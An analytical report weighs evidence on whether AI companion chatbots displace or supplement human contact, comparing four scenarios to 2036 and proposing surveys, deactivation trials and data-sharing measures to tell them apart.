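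None of this shows that companions increase human contact, and neither do the main trials. In one five-week trial, people who talked to a chatbot about personal matters came to like spending time with others more, but that doesn't mean they spent more time with them. There is also some tension within the scenario, because a companion that was very good at sending people back to their friends might lose many of its daily users.

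### Wide use that mostly displaces human contact

AI companions could displace a lot of human contact if general assistants became the first place most adults took their worries. This could happen without anyone looking for a companion, since people who ask an assistant for help with a task can end up confiding in it.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* reports a result from the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

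| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal matters | Fell by 10.3% | Rose by 11.6% |
| Anything they liked | Fell by 5.4% | Rose by 9.5% |
| Impersonal matters | Little change | Little change |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the difference between topics is good evidence that personal conversations shift people's preferences. ChatGPT had no instructions to act as a companion, and the conversations needed to last only five minutes a day. The displacement scenario would be easy to believe if preferences kept moving at a similar pace for years, but the shift might level off after the first month, once the novelty of a sympathetic chatbot had passed. Participants also only stated a preference, and the assigned topic made almost no difference to their loneliness.

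PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes experiments suggesting that comfort from a chatbot can make human support seem less necessary. The participants were students who read imagined scenarios, so the results are only suggestive.

This scenario requires both that use reach 40%, which is above the middle half of the expert panel's forecasts, and that each minute of use displace six times as much contact as a minute of television. Either is possible, but the second would have to be true of the average user, not just of people who are very attached to a companion.

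### The split and the inequality argument

The most developed argument for a split is *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Nature Human Behaviour, September 2026), by Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, three researchers in Singapore. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), the paper proposes that companions have a "rich-get-richer" effect. People with strong families and friendships use a companion to supplement those relationships, for example to rehearse a hard conversation or to cope with stress until a partner is free. People who are lonely or can't get mental health care use it as a substitute, so they get less practice with other people and their social skills decline, which makes human company harder still.

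The researchers add that harm occurs when several protections fail together, and they consider weak regulation the most urgent gap. Their paper organises existing research and includes no new trial. They argue both that isolated people are more likely to use companions as a substitute and that companions do them more harm. These two claims need separate tests.

#### People with few friends

The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Character.AI users with smaller social networks are only slightly more likely to seek companionship, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation of network size, but Zhang and colleagues found that these users also confided in chatbots more. SmarterArticles cites a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely. But 3% of the students said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts, so a substitute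 may sometimes be very valuable to an isolated person.

The second claim has much less support. The Character.AI survey did not find that companionship use was more strongly linked to lower well-being among people with few friends than among others, and a statistical comparison favoured the model with no such difference by about 6.5 to 1. Stanford HAI nevertheless summarised the survey under a headline about worsening loneliness for "vulnerable users".

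That test is inconclusive. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.22 lower on well-being at an average network size. The 95% range for how this gap changes with each standard deviation increase in network size runs from a 0.28 decrease to a 0.14 increase. If the gap shrinks by 0.28, isolated users would have a gap of 0.50 and well-connected users would have none, as the Singapore researchers predict. If it grows by 0.14, isolated users would have the smaller gap.

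Another result from the survey can support either side. Having more friends was less strongly linked to higher well-being among heavy chatbot users, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit of friendship. But the same coefficient also means that heavy use was more strongly linked to higher well-being among people with fewer friends, so they may benefit more from it. The association was 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below the average network size and 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above it.

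#### Teenagers

The evidence on teenagers shows that companions can provide support or replace human company, but not how often each occurs. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* identified 53 topics in its material on teenagers and companions, ranging from emotional support and rehearsing relationships to dependence and the replacement of human company. De Freitas notes that 12% of teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had used companions for emotional or mental health support.

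Arizona State University's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026) summarises a commentary in The Lancet Child and Adolescent Health. The commentary raises the concern that teenagers who ask chatbots about friendship, family conflict and romance may learn to handle relationships differently. It draws on surveys and a panel of high school students, which cannot show whether teenagers who use chatbots this way have worse social skills.

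The claim that companions stunt social skills remains untested in teenagers, the age group where it matters most, because the main trials enrolled adults or university students. People aged 13 to 17 in 2026 will be 23 to 27 in 2036. If the claim is right, much of the damage would appear among young adults, whose time with others was already falling before companions arrived.

#### Older people living alone

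Studies of older people mostly point towards a benefit, including for those with few contacts. For *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026), Chen, Yang and Chang surveyed 427 people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, and the difference was largest among the least connected, the reverse of a rich-get-richer pattern. It was 1.6 points at the lower quartile of social connection and 0.7 at the upper quartile, on a three-question scale that usually runs from 3 to 9.

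The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show that AI made anyone less lonely. People who found a companion disappointing may have stopped using it, which would leave mostly satisfied users. The sample was not random, and 39% of respondents used AI for companionship, compared with 1% of Americans aged 65 and over in Pew's poll.

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of robots, voice assistants and chatbots for older people. Ten of the studies were of people living alone. Across the ten studies with usable loneliness scores, loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations from start to finish. That calculation has no comparison group, so attention from researchers or the passage of time could explain some of the fall. Only one of the 17 studies used a large language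 model. None measured social isolation with a validated scale, so the review can't show whether participants saw more or less of other people.

Randomized trials would be more convincing, but few exist. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three, with 190 participants in total. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% range ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, which is compatible with either a very large benefit or serious harm.

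*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent use of an AI smart speaker was associated with less loneliness two months later. Everyone in a 12-week study of 50 people used a voice assistant, so the results can't show what would have happened without one.

#### Where the dividing line may fall

How much people depend on a companion may matter more than how many friends they have. Chen and colleagues found that among users in Guangzhou with the same frequency of use and level of social connection, those who depended more on AI were lonelier. Among Character.AI users, the gap in well-being between those who mainly wanted companionship and everyone else was wider for people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. This pattern appeared only when Zhang and colleagues grouped users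 by their stated main use, not by how they described their relationship with the chatbot.

These are correlations, and distress could just as easily cause dependence as result from it. *Living with AI Companions* treats who gains and who withdraws as an open question. Still, a split between dependent users and everyone else fits the evidence better than a split between people with few friends and people with many.

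Use is also uneven enough to make a split plausible. The social users studied by Sahandi and Banks averaged 5.5 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 7.5 hours. A standard deviation larger than the average usually means that many people spend little time and a few spend a great deal.

### Romance and the search for a partner

The share of users who have a romantic relationship with an AI depends heavily on the product. *Human 2.0?* cites an estimate of about half for Replika. On Character.AI, 11.8% of people in the first survey described their relationship in romantic terms. In the follow-up study, which grouped the descriptions differently, 3.3% of continuing users did so at the start and 3.6% a year later, with no sign of a general drift from friendship to romance.

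Many companion users also have a human partner. At the start of the follow-up study, 59% of the Character.AI users were in a romantic relationship. Single people in the original survey used chatbots slightly less intensively than people with partners and were about 5 percentage points less likely to use them mainly for companionship. A companion could still harm a user's relationship, for instance if one partner stopped confiding in the other.

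Single people were more likely to return for the second survey, so the rise in the share of participants who were single, from 41% to 52%, is not evidence that AI companions break up couples.

The effect of AI companions on the search for a partner is unknown. A shy person might gain confidence from practicing with one and start dating, or might feel less need to date. To find out, researchers would have to follow single people for several years and record whether they looked for a partner, went on dates and moved in with someone.

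Claims about birth rates are more speculative still, because they assume that companions prevent partnerships and that those partnerships would have produced children. Suppose that 5% of adults of childbearing age had a romantic AI companion in 2036, and that it kept a fifth of them from forming a partnership (both figures are invented). If the affected 1% of adults would otherwise have had children at the average rate, births would be about 1% lower. Housing costs, changes in immigration or a recession could easily hide a difference of that size. Birth rates in many rich countries were also falling long before 2022, so a further decline would not show that companions were responsible.

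### Harm from ordinary use of assistants

Human contact could fall even if companionship use stalled at 10%, because using AI for other purposes may also reduce it. Zhao and colleagues paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using it, and those users saw more of other people, even though most had used AI mainly for work.

If 60% of adults used an assistant every day in 2036 and each lost 2 minutes of contact a day because of it (both figures are invented), the average adult would lose 1.2 minutes a day. That is twelve times the loss from companionship in the plateau scenario and more than the loss in the split scenario. If the small effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found also applied to all these users, it would raise average loneliness by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.024 at today's level of use.

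In an exploratory analysis of changes in people's social lives after one week, Zhao and colleagues estimated that greater satisfaction with social life accounted for about twice as much of the fall in loneliness as extra time spent socializing, though the margins of error overlap. A short exchange with a colleague might therefore matter more than its length suggests.

Using AI for tasks may affect relationships differently from confiding in it. In the ChatGPT trial, people assigned to impersonal topics hardly changed their preference for human support. Someone could therefore still prefer to confide in friends but talk to them less often, because they ask them for fewer favours. This loss of contact would add to the effects of companions in any of the four scenarios. In the plateau scenario, loneliness could rise even though few people had a companion, and researchers using survey data might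 wrongly attribute the rise to companions.

### How well the evidence supports each scenario

The low plateau and the split have the best support. If each possible outcome is assigned to the scenario it most resembles, reasonable probabilities are 40% for the plateau, 30% for the split, and 15% each for wide supplementation and wide displacement. These are judgements and do not come from a model. Someone who trusted the expert panel more would lower the plateau's probability by perhaps 10 points, since the panel's medians imply that about a quarter of adults will use companions daily in 2036.

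The case for the plateau is strongest on adoption, because it is based on what people did when they were free to stop. But they were using the products of 2024 to 2026, and a much better companion could keep more of them. The evidence for the split is mostly correlational, although several findings support it: time spent is very uneven, intensive users are the most likely to stay, and dependent users are lonelier. Its weakest part is the claim that the people who withdraw will be those who began with the fewest friends, and the results from Guangzhou count against that claim.

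One good randomized result supports the wide displacement scenario by showing a shift in whom people would rather confide in, but no study has yet shown a matching fall in contact. Wide supplementation is supported by plausible stories and satisfied users, with even less direct evidence of a change in contact. The two scenarios deserve similar odds mainly because the average displacement rate among people who chose a companion for themselves is unknown and could be positive or negative.

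## Signals that would tell the scenarios apart

Seven measurements would help show which scenario is coming true. The table gives the latest reading for each, and what later readings should look like if companions mostly displace human contact, mostly add to it, or leave most users unharmed while a small group withdraws. "Confidant" here means a person someone can talk to about important private matters.

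| Measurement | Latest reading | Displacement | Supplementation | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily companionship use, with fixed wording | 6% of US adults in July 2025 | Heads towards 40% | Heads towards 25% | Heads towards 25% |
| Time with others, for users and non-users in one panel | Less for more intense Character.AI users, with no non-users for comparison | Falls for typical users after they start | Steady or rising | Falls only for heavy users |
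| People with no human confidant | 7% of 15- to 22-year-olds in 16 countries lack a strong in-person friendship | More among users generally | No change | More among heavy users |
| Human contact after companion users stop | No known trial; it rose among regular ChatGPT users | Rises for most | Steady or falling | Rises only for heavy users |
| Share of companion time from the heaviest 12% of users | About 44%, a rough estimate | Falls as typical users spend longer | Little change | Stays near 45% or rises |
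| Users still active after a year | About 75% of the Character.AI users reached | High for most users | High enough to sustain wide use | High for heavy users, lower for others |
| New friendships and partnerships, by age | None that separates companion users | Fewer among users, especially the young | As many or more | Fewer among heavy users |

Daily use is the only one of the seven signals that somebody has to measure by a set date, because the first of the forecasts Murphy and colleagues collected closes on 1 January 2028. The other six have no known measurement date because they depend on researchers choosing to start or repeat a study.

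In both the supplementation and split scenarios, a quarter of adults use a companion daily, so adoption figures can't distinguish them. Average contact wouldn't distinguish them well either, because users in the split scenario lose only 2.8 minutes of contact a day on average, though the heaviest users lose 45. Researchers therefore need to report results for light and heavy users separately.

### Daily use with fixed wording

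A forecaster should track how answers to one poll question change over time and ignore differences between polls. If true daily use starts at 3% and rises in a straight line, it will gain about 3 points by the end of 2030 if it is heading for a plateau of 10%, 11 points if the plateau is 25%, and 18 points if it is 40%. AP-NORC's question started at 6%, so its result would then be about 9%, 17% or 24%. Careless answers should barely affect this comparison if they inflate every reading by the same amount.

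If AP-NORC repeated its poll with the same sample size, a rise from 6% would be statistically significant only if the new figure were nearly 9%. Pew's larger sample could detect a rise from 4% to 5%, but Pew doesn't ask how often people use chatbots for company. Pew Research Center (2026) lists five surveys since December 2022, mostly 8 to 12 months apart, in which it asked how much people had heard about AI. It is therefore plausible that Pew will measure companionship use again in 2027, and adding a frequency scale would make the results much more useful.

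Survey results can fluctuate even when the wording stays the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of mostly the same Americans, taken four months apart with the same question. The share who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July. Sampling error doesn't easily explain a drop that large. Summer holidays might account for some of it, but use also fell among people aged 65 and over. Pollsters should ask about companions at the same time each year and wait for a third reading before announcing a trend.

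Improving a survey question can also make it harder to track change over time. The first survey in *Living with AI Companions* asked Character.AI users to choose one main purpose, and the second asked them to rate each purpose separately. The new version describes mixed motives better, but the researchers acknowledge that it makes the two waves harder to compare. Asking both versions together at least once would be safest.

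### Contact, confidants and stopping

People who choose AI companions may already differ from those who don't, so a panel should measure each person's time with others before, during and after companion use. It should also include people who never use one. The Character.AI study measured contact with others only in its second survey. A third survey of the same people would show whether contact fell among those whose use had grown.

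Following the same people also makes estimates of change more precise. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by about 12 points. The confidence interval for that rise was 9.7 points wide when comparing the two samples, and 7.1 points wide when measuring the change in each person's answer. Narrowing the first interval to 7.1 points would have required almost twice as many respondents.

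Survey questions about confidants must specify humans, or some users will name their chatbot. They also need a large sample. If 3% of adults were heavy users, a poll of 1,437 adults would include about 43 of them, and an estimate that 20% of those heavy users had no confidant would have a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points. A cheaper early sign is whether people say they would rather talk with AI or with friends and family, a question used in *The Rise of AI Companions*. In 2026, 11% of companion users preferred AI. An increase in that share would matter most if it came from people who used to prefer friends and family.

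Deactivation experiments with companion users would provide the best evidence on displacement. The scenarios imply very different results:

| Scenario | Expected change in contact when users stop | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use that displaces | +18 minutes a day | About 175 |
| Wide use that supplements | −3 minutes a day | About 6,300 |
| Split, heavy users only | +45 minutes a day | About 30 |

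The last column gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming that daily contact has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, which is an invented figure. Strong displacement would be fairly easy to detect, but supplementation would be very hard to prove. A trial with 200 people in each group that found no significant change would count against the displacement scenario but couldn't distinguish a small benefit from no effect.

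Recruitment would be difficult. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to enrol 625. If about one in eight daily chatbot users talks to a chatbot for company every day, enrolling 625 of them by the same method would require screening about 63,000 people. Recruiting through companion apps would be quicker. The researchers would also need to block apps on phones, which Zhao and colleagues' browser extension could not do. The trial should last months, because the gap in socializing time between Zhao and colleagues' two groups was still widening at the end of two weeks.

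### Heavy users, retention and new relationships

Unequal use alone is weak evidence for a split. In the split scenario, the heaviest 12% of users account for 45% of all time spent with companions. If the hours reported by the social users in Sahandi and Banks's study follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for quantities with a few very large values, the heaviest 12% already account for about 44%. Many harmless hobbies are probably just as uneven. The split becomes more likely only if heavy users also see other people less as their use grows.

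Retention is a good test of the low plateau, provided that researchers don't count switching products as quitting. *Living with AI Companions* describes the 108 people who had quit as having stopped using Character.AI in one passage, and as no longer using chatbots in another. Character.AI would lose a user who moved to ChatGPT, but that person might still use AI for company. The most useful statistic would be the share of each month's new users who still use any AI for company 12 months later.

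Researchers should count new friendships and partnerships rather than the share of users who are single. They could ask panel members whether they had made a close friend, begun a relationship or moved in with a partner since the last survey. If 15% of single people under 30 started a relationship in a year, and companions reduced this to 12% (both figures are invented), detecting the difference would take about 2,000 single users and 2,000 similar non-users. Folk and Dunn already asked about new relationships and break-ups in their 12-month panel, so they could examine whether chatbot use predicted either, though their sample may be too small to settle the question.

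### What the American Time Use Survey could detect

If 15% of adults each socialized 18 minutes less a day, the average across all adults would fall by 2.7 minutes. The American Time Use Survey would probably not detect that drop, even if it all happened within one year.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics based its 2025 results on about 6,100 interviews, each covering one day. On that day 30.4% of people socialized, for an average of 115 minutes, and everyone else counted as zero. Assume that the standard deviation among those who socialized was also 115 minutes. The standard deviation for the whole sample is then:

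√(0.304 × (115² + 115²) − 35²) ≈ 83 minutes

This is more than twice the average of 35 minutes, partly because someone who sees friends every Saturday counts as zero minutes on the other six days.

Half of the diaries cover weekends, when people socialize about twice as much as on weekdays, so statisticians give each weekend diary less weight. If this and other weighting leaves 6,100 interviews as precise as about 4,070 equally weighted ones, the standard error (the typical sampling error in an average) for one year is 83/√4,070, or 1.3 minutes. For the difference between two years, the standard error is 1.3 × √2, or 1.8 minutes, and the margin of error is about twice that, or 3.6 minutes.

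A true fall of 2.7 minutes is smaller than the margin, and the survey would have only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant change. An 80% chance would require either a fall of about 5 minutes or about 22,000 interviews a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey* had projected about 8,520 interviews a year, at a response rate of 35.7%. Even that many interviews would raise the chance only to about 40%.

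Combining three years of interviews and comparing them with the next three would provide nearly enough data. But socializing was already falling by 0.4 to 0.6 minutes a year, so that trend alone would produce a drop of 1.2 to 1.8 minutes between the two periods. Companions will also spread gradually, and a loss of 2.7 minutes over ten years averages 0.27 minutes a year, which is less than the existing decline.

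Adding a question about companion use would help far more than adding interviews. Interviewers already ask additional sets of questions after the diary, so it could be included there. If 15% of respondents were users, the margin of error for the difference between users and non-users would be about 7 minutes, so an 18-minute gap would be clear. At today's estimated 3%, the margin would be about 15 minutes. But because each person takes part only once, the gap would include any difference that existed before people started using companions.

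The American Time Use Survey should continue, since it received approval on 29 September 2025, a day before its previous approval expired (Woods and Denton, 2025, *Comments received in regulations.gov on the American Time Use Survey*). Results for 2026 should appear around June 2027. The Bureau is considering letting people complete diaries online. That could shift the averages just as companion use grows, unless the Bureau runs both methods side by side for a while.

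### Why downloads and loneliness rates are weak signals

Downloads mostly measure curiosity and advertising. Someone who begins confiding in ChatGPT after two years of using it for work adds no new download, so the displacement scenario could come true even while downloads of companion apps fell.

National loneliness rates would be a poor signal because they have many other causes, including illness, housing, working from home and the economy, and companions would change them very little. If 20% of adults are lonely and loneliness scores follow a bell curve, companions that made 40% of adults lonelier by 0.2 standard deviations would raise the national rate to about 22.4%. Companions that made 3% of adults lonelier by 0.5 standard deviations would raise it to 20.5%. Gallup's American rate has moved by more than that since 2022 without any clear link to companions. A falling rate wouldn't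 prove that companions were harmless, because people might be recovering from something else.

### Age limits and sudden changes as experiments

New laws could help researchers separate cause from self-selection. New York's restrictions for minors begin on 1 January 2027, and most of California's begin on 1 July, so for six months researchers can compare the two states. The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

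effect of the law = change in New York − change in comparison states

effect per person who stops = effect on contact ÷ fall in the share of people who use companions

As an invented example, suppose that daily use among New York's 16- and 17-year-olds falls from 12% to 6% and stays the same elsewhere. Suppose also that these teenagers' average time with others rises by 0.9 minutes more than in the comparison states. Dividing 0.9 by 0.06 gives 15 more minutes with others for each teenager who stopped daily use.

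An ordinary survey could not measure such a small average change. If the standard deviation is 60 minutes, researchers would need about 140,000 teenagers in each group, both before and after the law. The time-use survey probably includes fewer than 20 New Yorkers aged 15 to 17 a year. If researchers instead followed teenagers who already used a companion daily, and half of them stopped, the average change would be 7.5 minutes and about 2,000 teenagers per group would be enough. Researchers would have to identify those teenagers before the law took effect, which leaves less than a month in New York.

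The calculation also assumes that the law affects contact only by making some people stop using chatbots. But New York's law changes what chatbots can do for minors, so teenagers who keep using them will have a colder product, and the 15 minutes would include any effect on them. Some teenagers will also claim to be adults. If companies apply New York's rules across the country, researchers will have no unaffected states for comparison, though they could still compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds.

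As more states and countries introduce age limits, researchers should compare places that have just adopted one with places that don't have one yet. Using New York as the comparison for California in late 2027 could mislead them, because the effects in New York might still be growing. Comparing whole states also captures any contact that users' friends lose or regain, which comparing users with non-users would miss.

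Researchers could also learn from sudden changes to companion services. The cases Do and colleagues collected occurred at a rate of about nine a year, so a permanent panel that surveyed companion users about their contact every month would catch several, even if researchers didn't know in advance which services would change. Users of unaffected services would provide the comparison. Changes users don't expect are the best cases for research, because people who know an app is closing may look for another companion first. Unannounced changes are also the most distressing, so researchers should study those that happen anyway and not ask companies to create them.

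### Data that companies would have to share

The Character.AI researchers could not tell whether changes to the platform had affected their results, because they had no access to its model updates, moderation policies or design changes. A dated record of such changes would be the easiest information for a company to provide. The company could also publish, without identifying anyone, how many users remain after a year and what share of total time comes from the heaviest 1% and 10% of users.

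To study cause and effect, researchers would need records of each consenting user's minutes and active days, age group, and any product test the company had assigned them to, linked to surveys about their contact with people. For example, a company that randomly gave some users a companion with longer memory could find out whether those users then saw their friends less. Researchers would seldom need the conversations. In Zhao and colleagues' follow-up, 326 of 442 people agreed to share records of their ChatGPT use. Those records did not confirm the drop in use that participants reported, so self-reports are a poor substitute.

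No current rule appears to require this kind of linked data:

- California's SB 243 requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. It does not ask for time spent or retention.
- Companies' answers to the Federal Trade Commission's 2025 inquiry go to the agency and not to outside researchers.
- The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from services that regulators have designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI is much too small. The rule would cover a general assistant only if regulators designated it.
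- Stock-market rules produced MiniMax's user figures, but they have not made the company keep reporting on its companion apps separately.

Voluntary cooperation by companies is therefore the most likely source of this evidence before 2030. Companies could share only favourable results, so researchers should publicly register their planned analyses in advance and have the right to publish whatever they find.

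### Early readings, 2027 to 2030

A signal should change a forecast only to the extent that it is more likely in one scenario than in the others. Suppose a trial finds that heavy users who stop gain at least 30 minutes of contact a day and other users gain none. If that result had a 60% chance in the split scenario and a 10% chance in each of the others (invented figures), it would raise the probability of the split from 30% to 72%. A poll showing 17% daily use in 2030 would hardly change the odds between the split and supplementation, because that figure is expected in both.

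The poll figures below assume AP-NORC's wording and steady growth.

| Scenario | Daily use in a poll at the end of 2027 | Daily use in a poll at the end of 2030 | Other evidence by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low plateau | 8% or less | Below 10% | Most new users stop within a year, and the number of heavy users doesn't grow |
| Wide use that supplements | About 11% | About 17% | Light and heavy users who stop gain no contact, and users make as many new friends as similar non-users |
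| Wide use that displaces | About 14% | Above 20% | Typical users who stop gain at least 10 minutes of contact a day |
| Split | About 11% | About 17% | Heavy users who stop gain at least 30 minutes a day, other users gain little, and more heavy users have no confidant |
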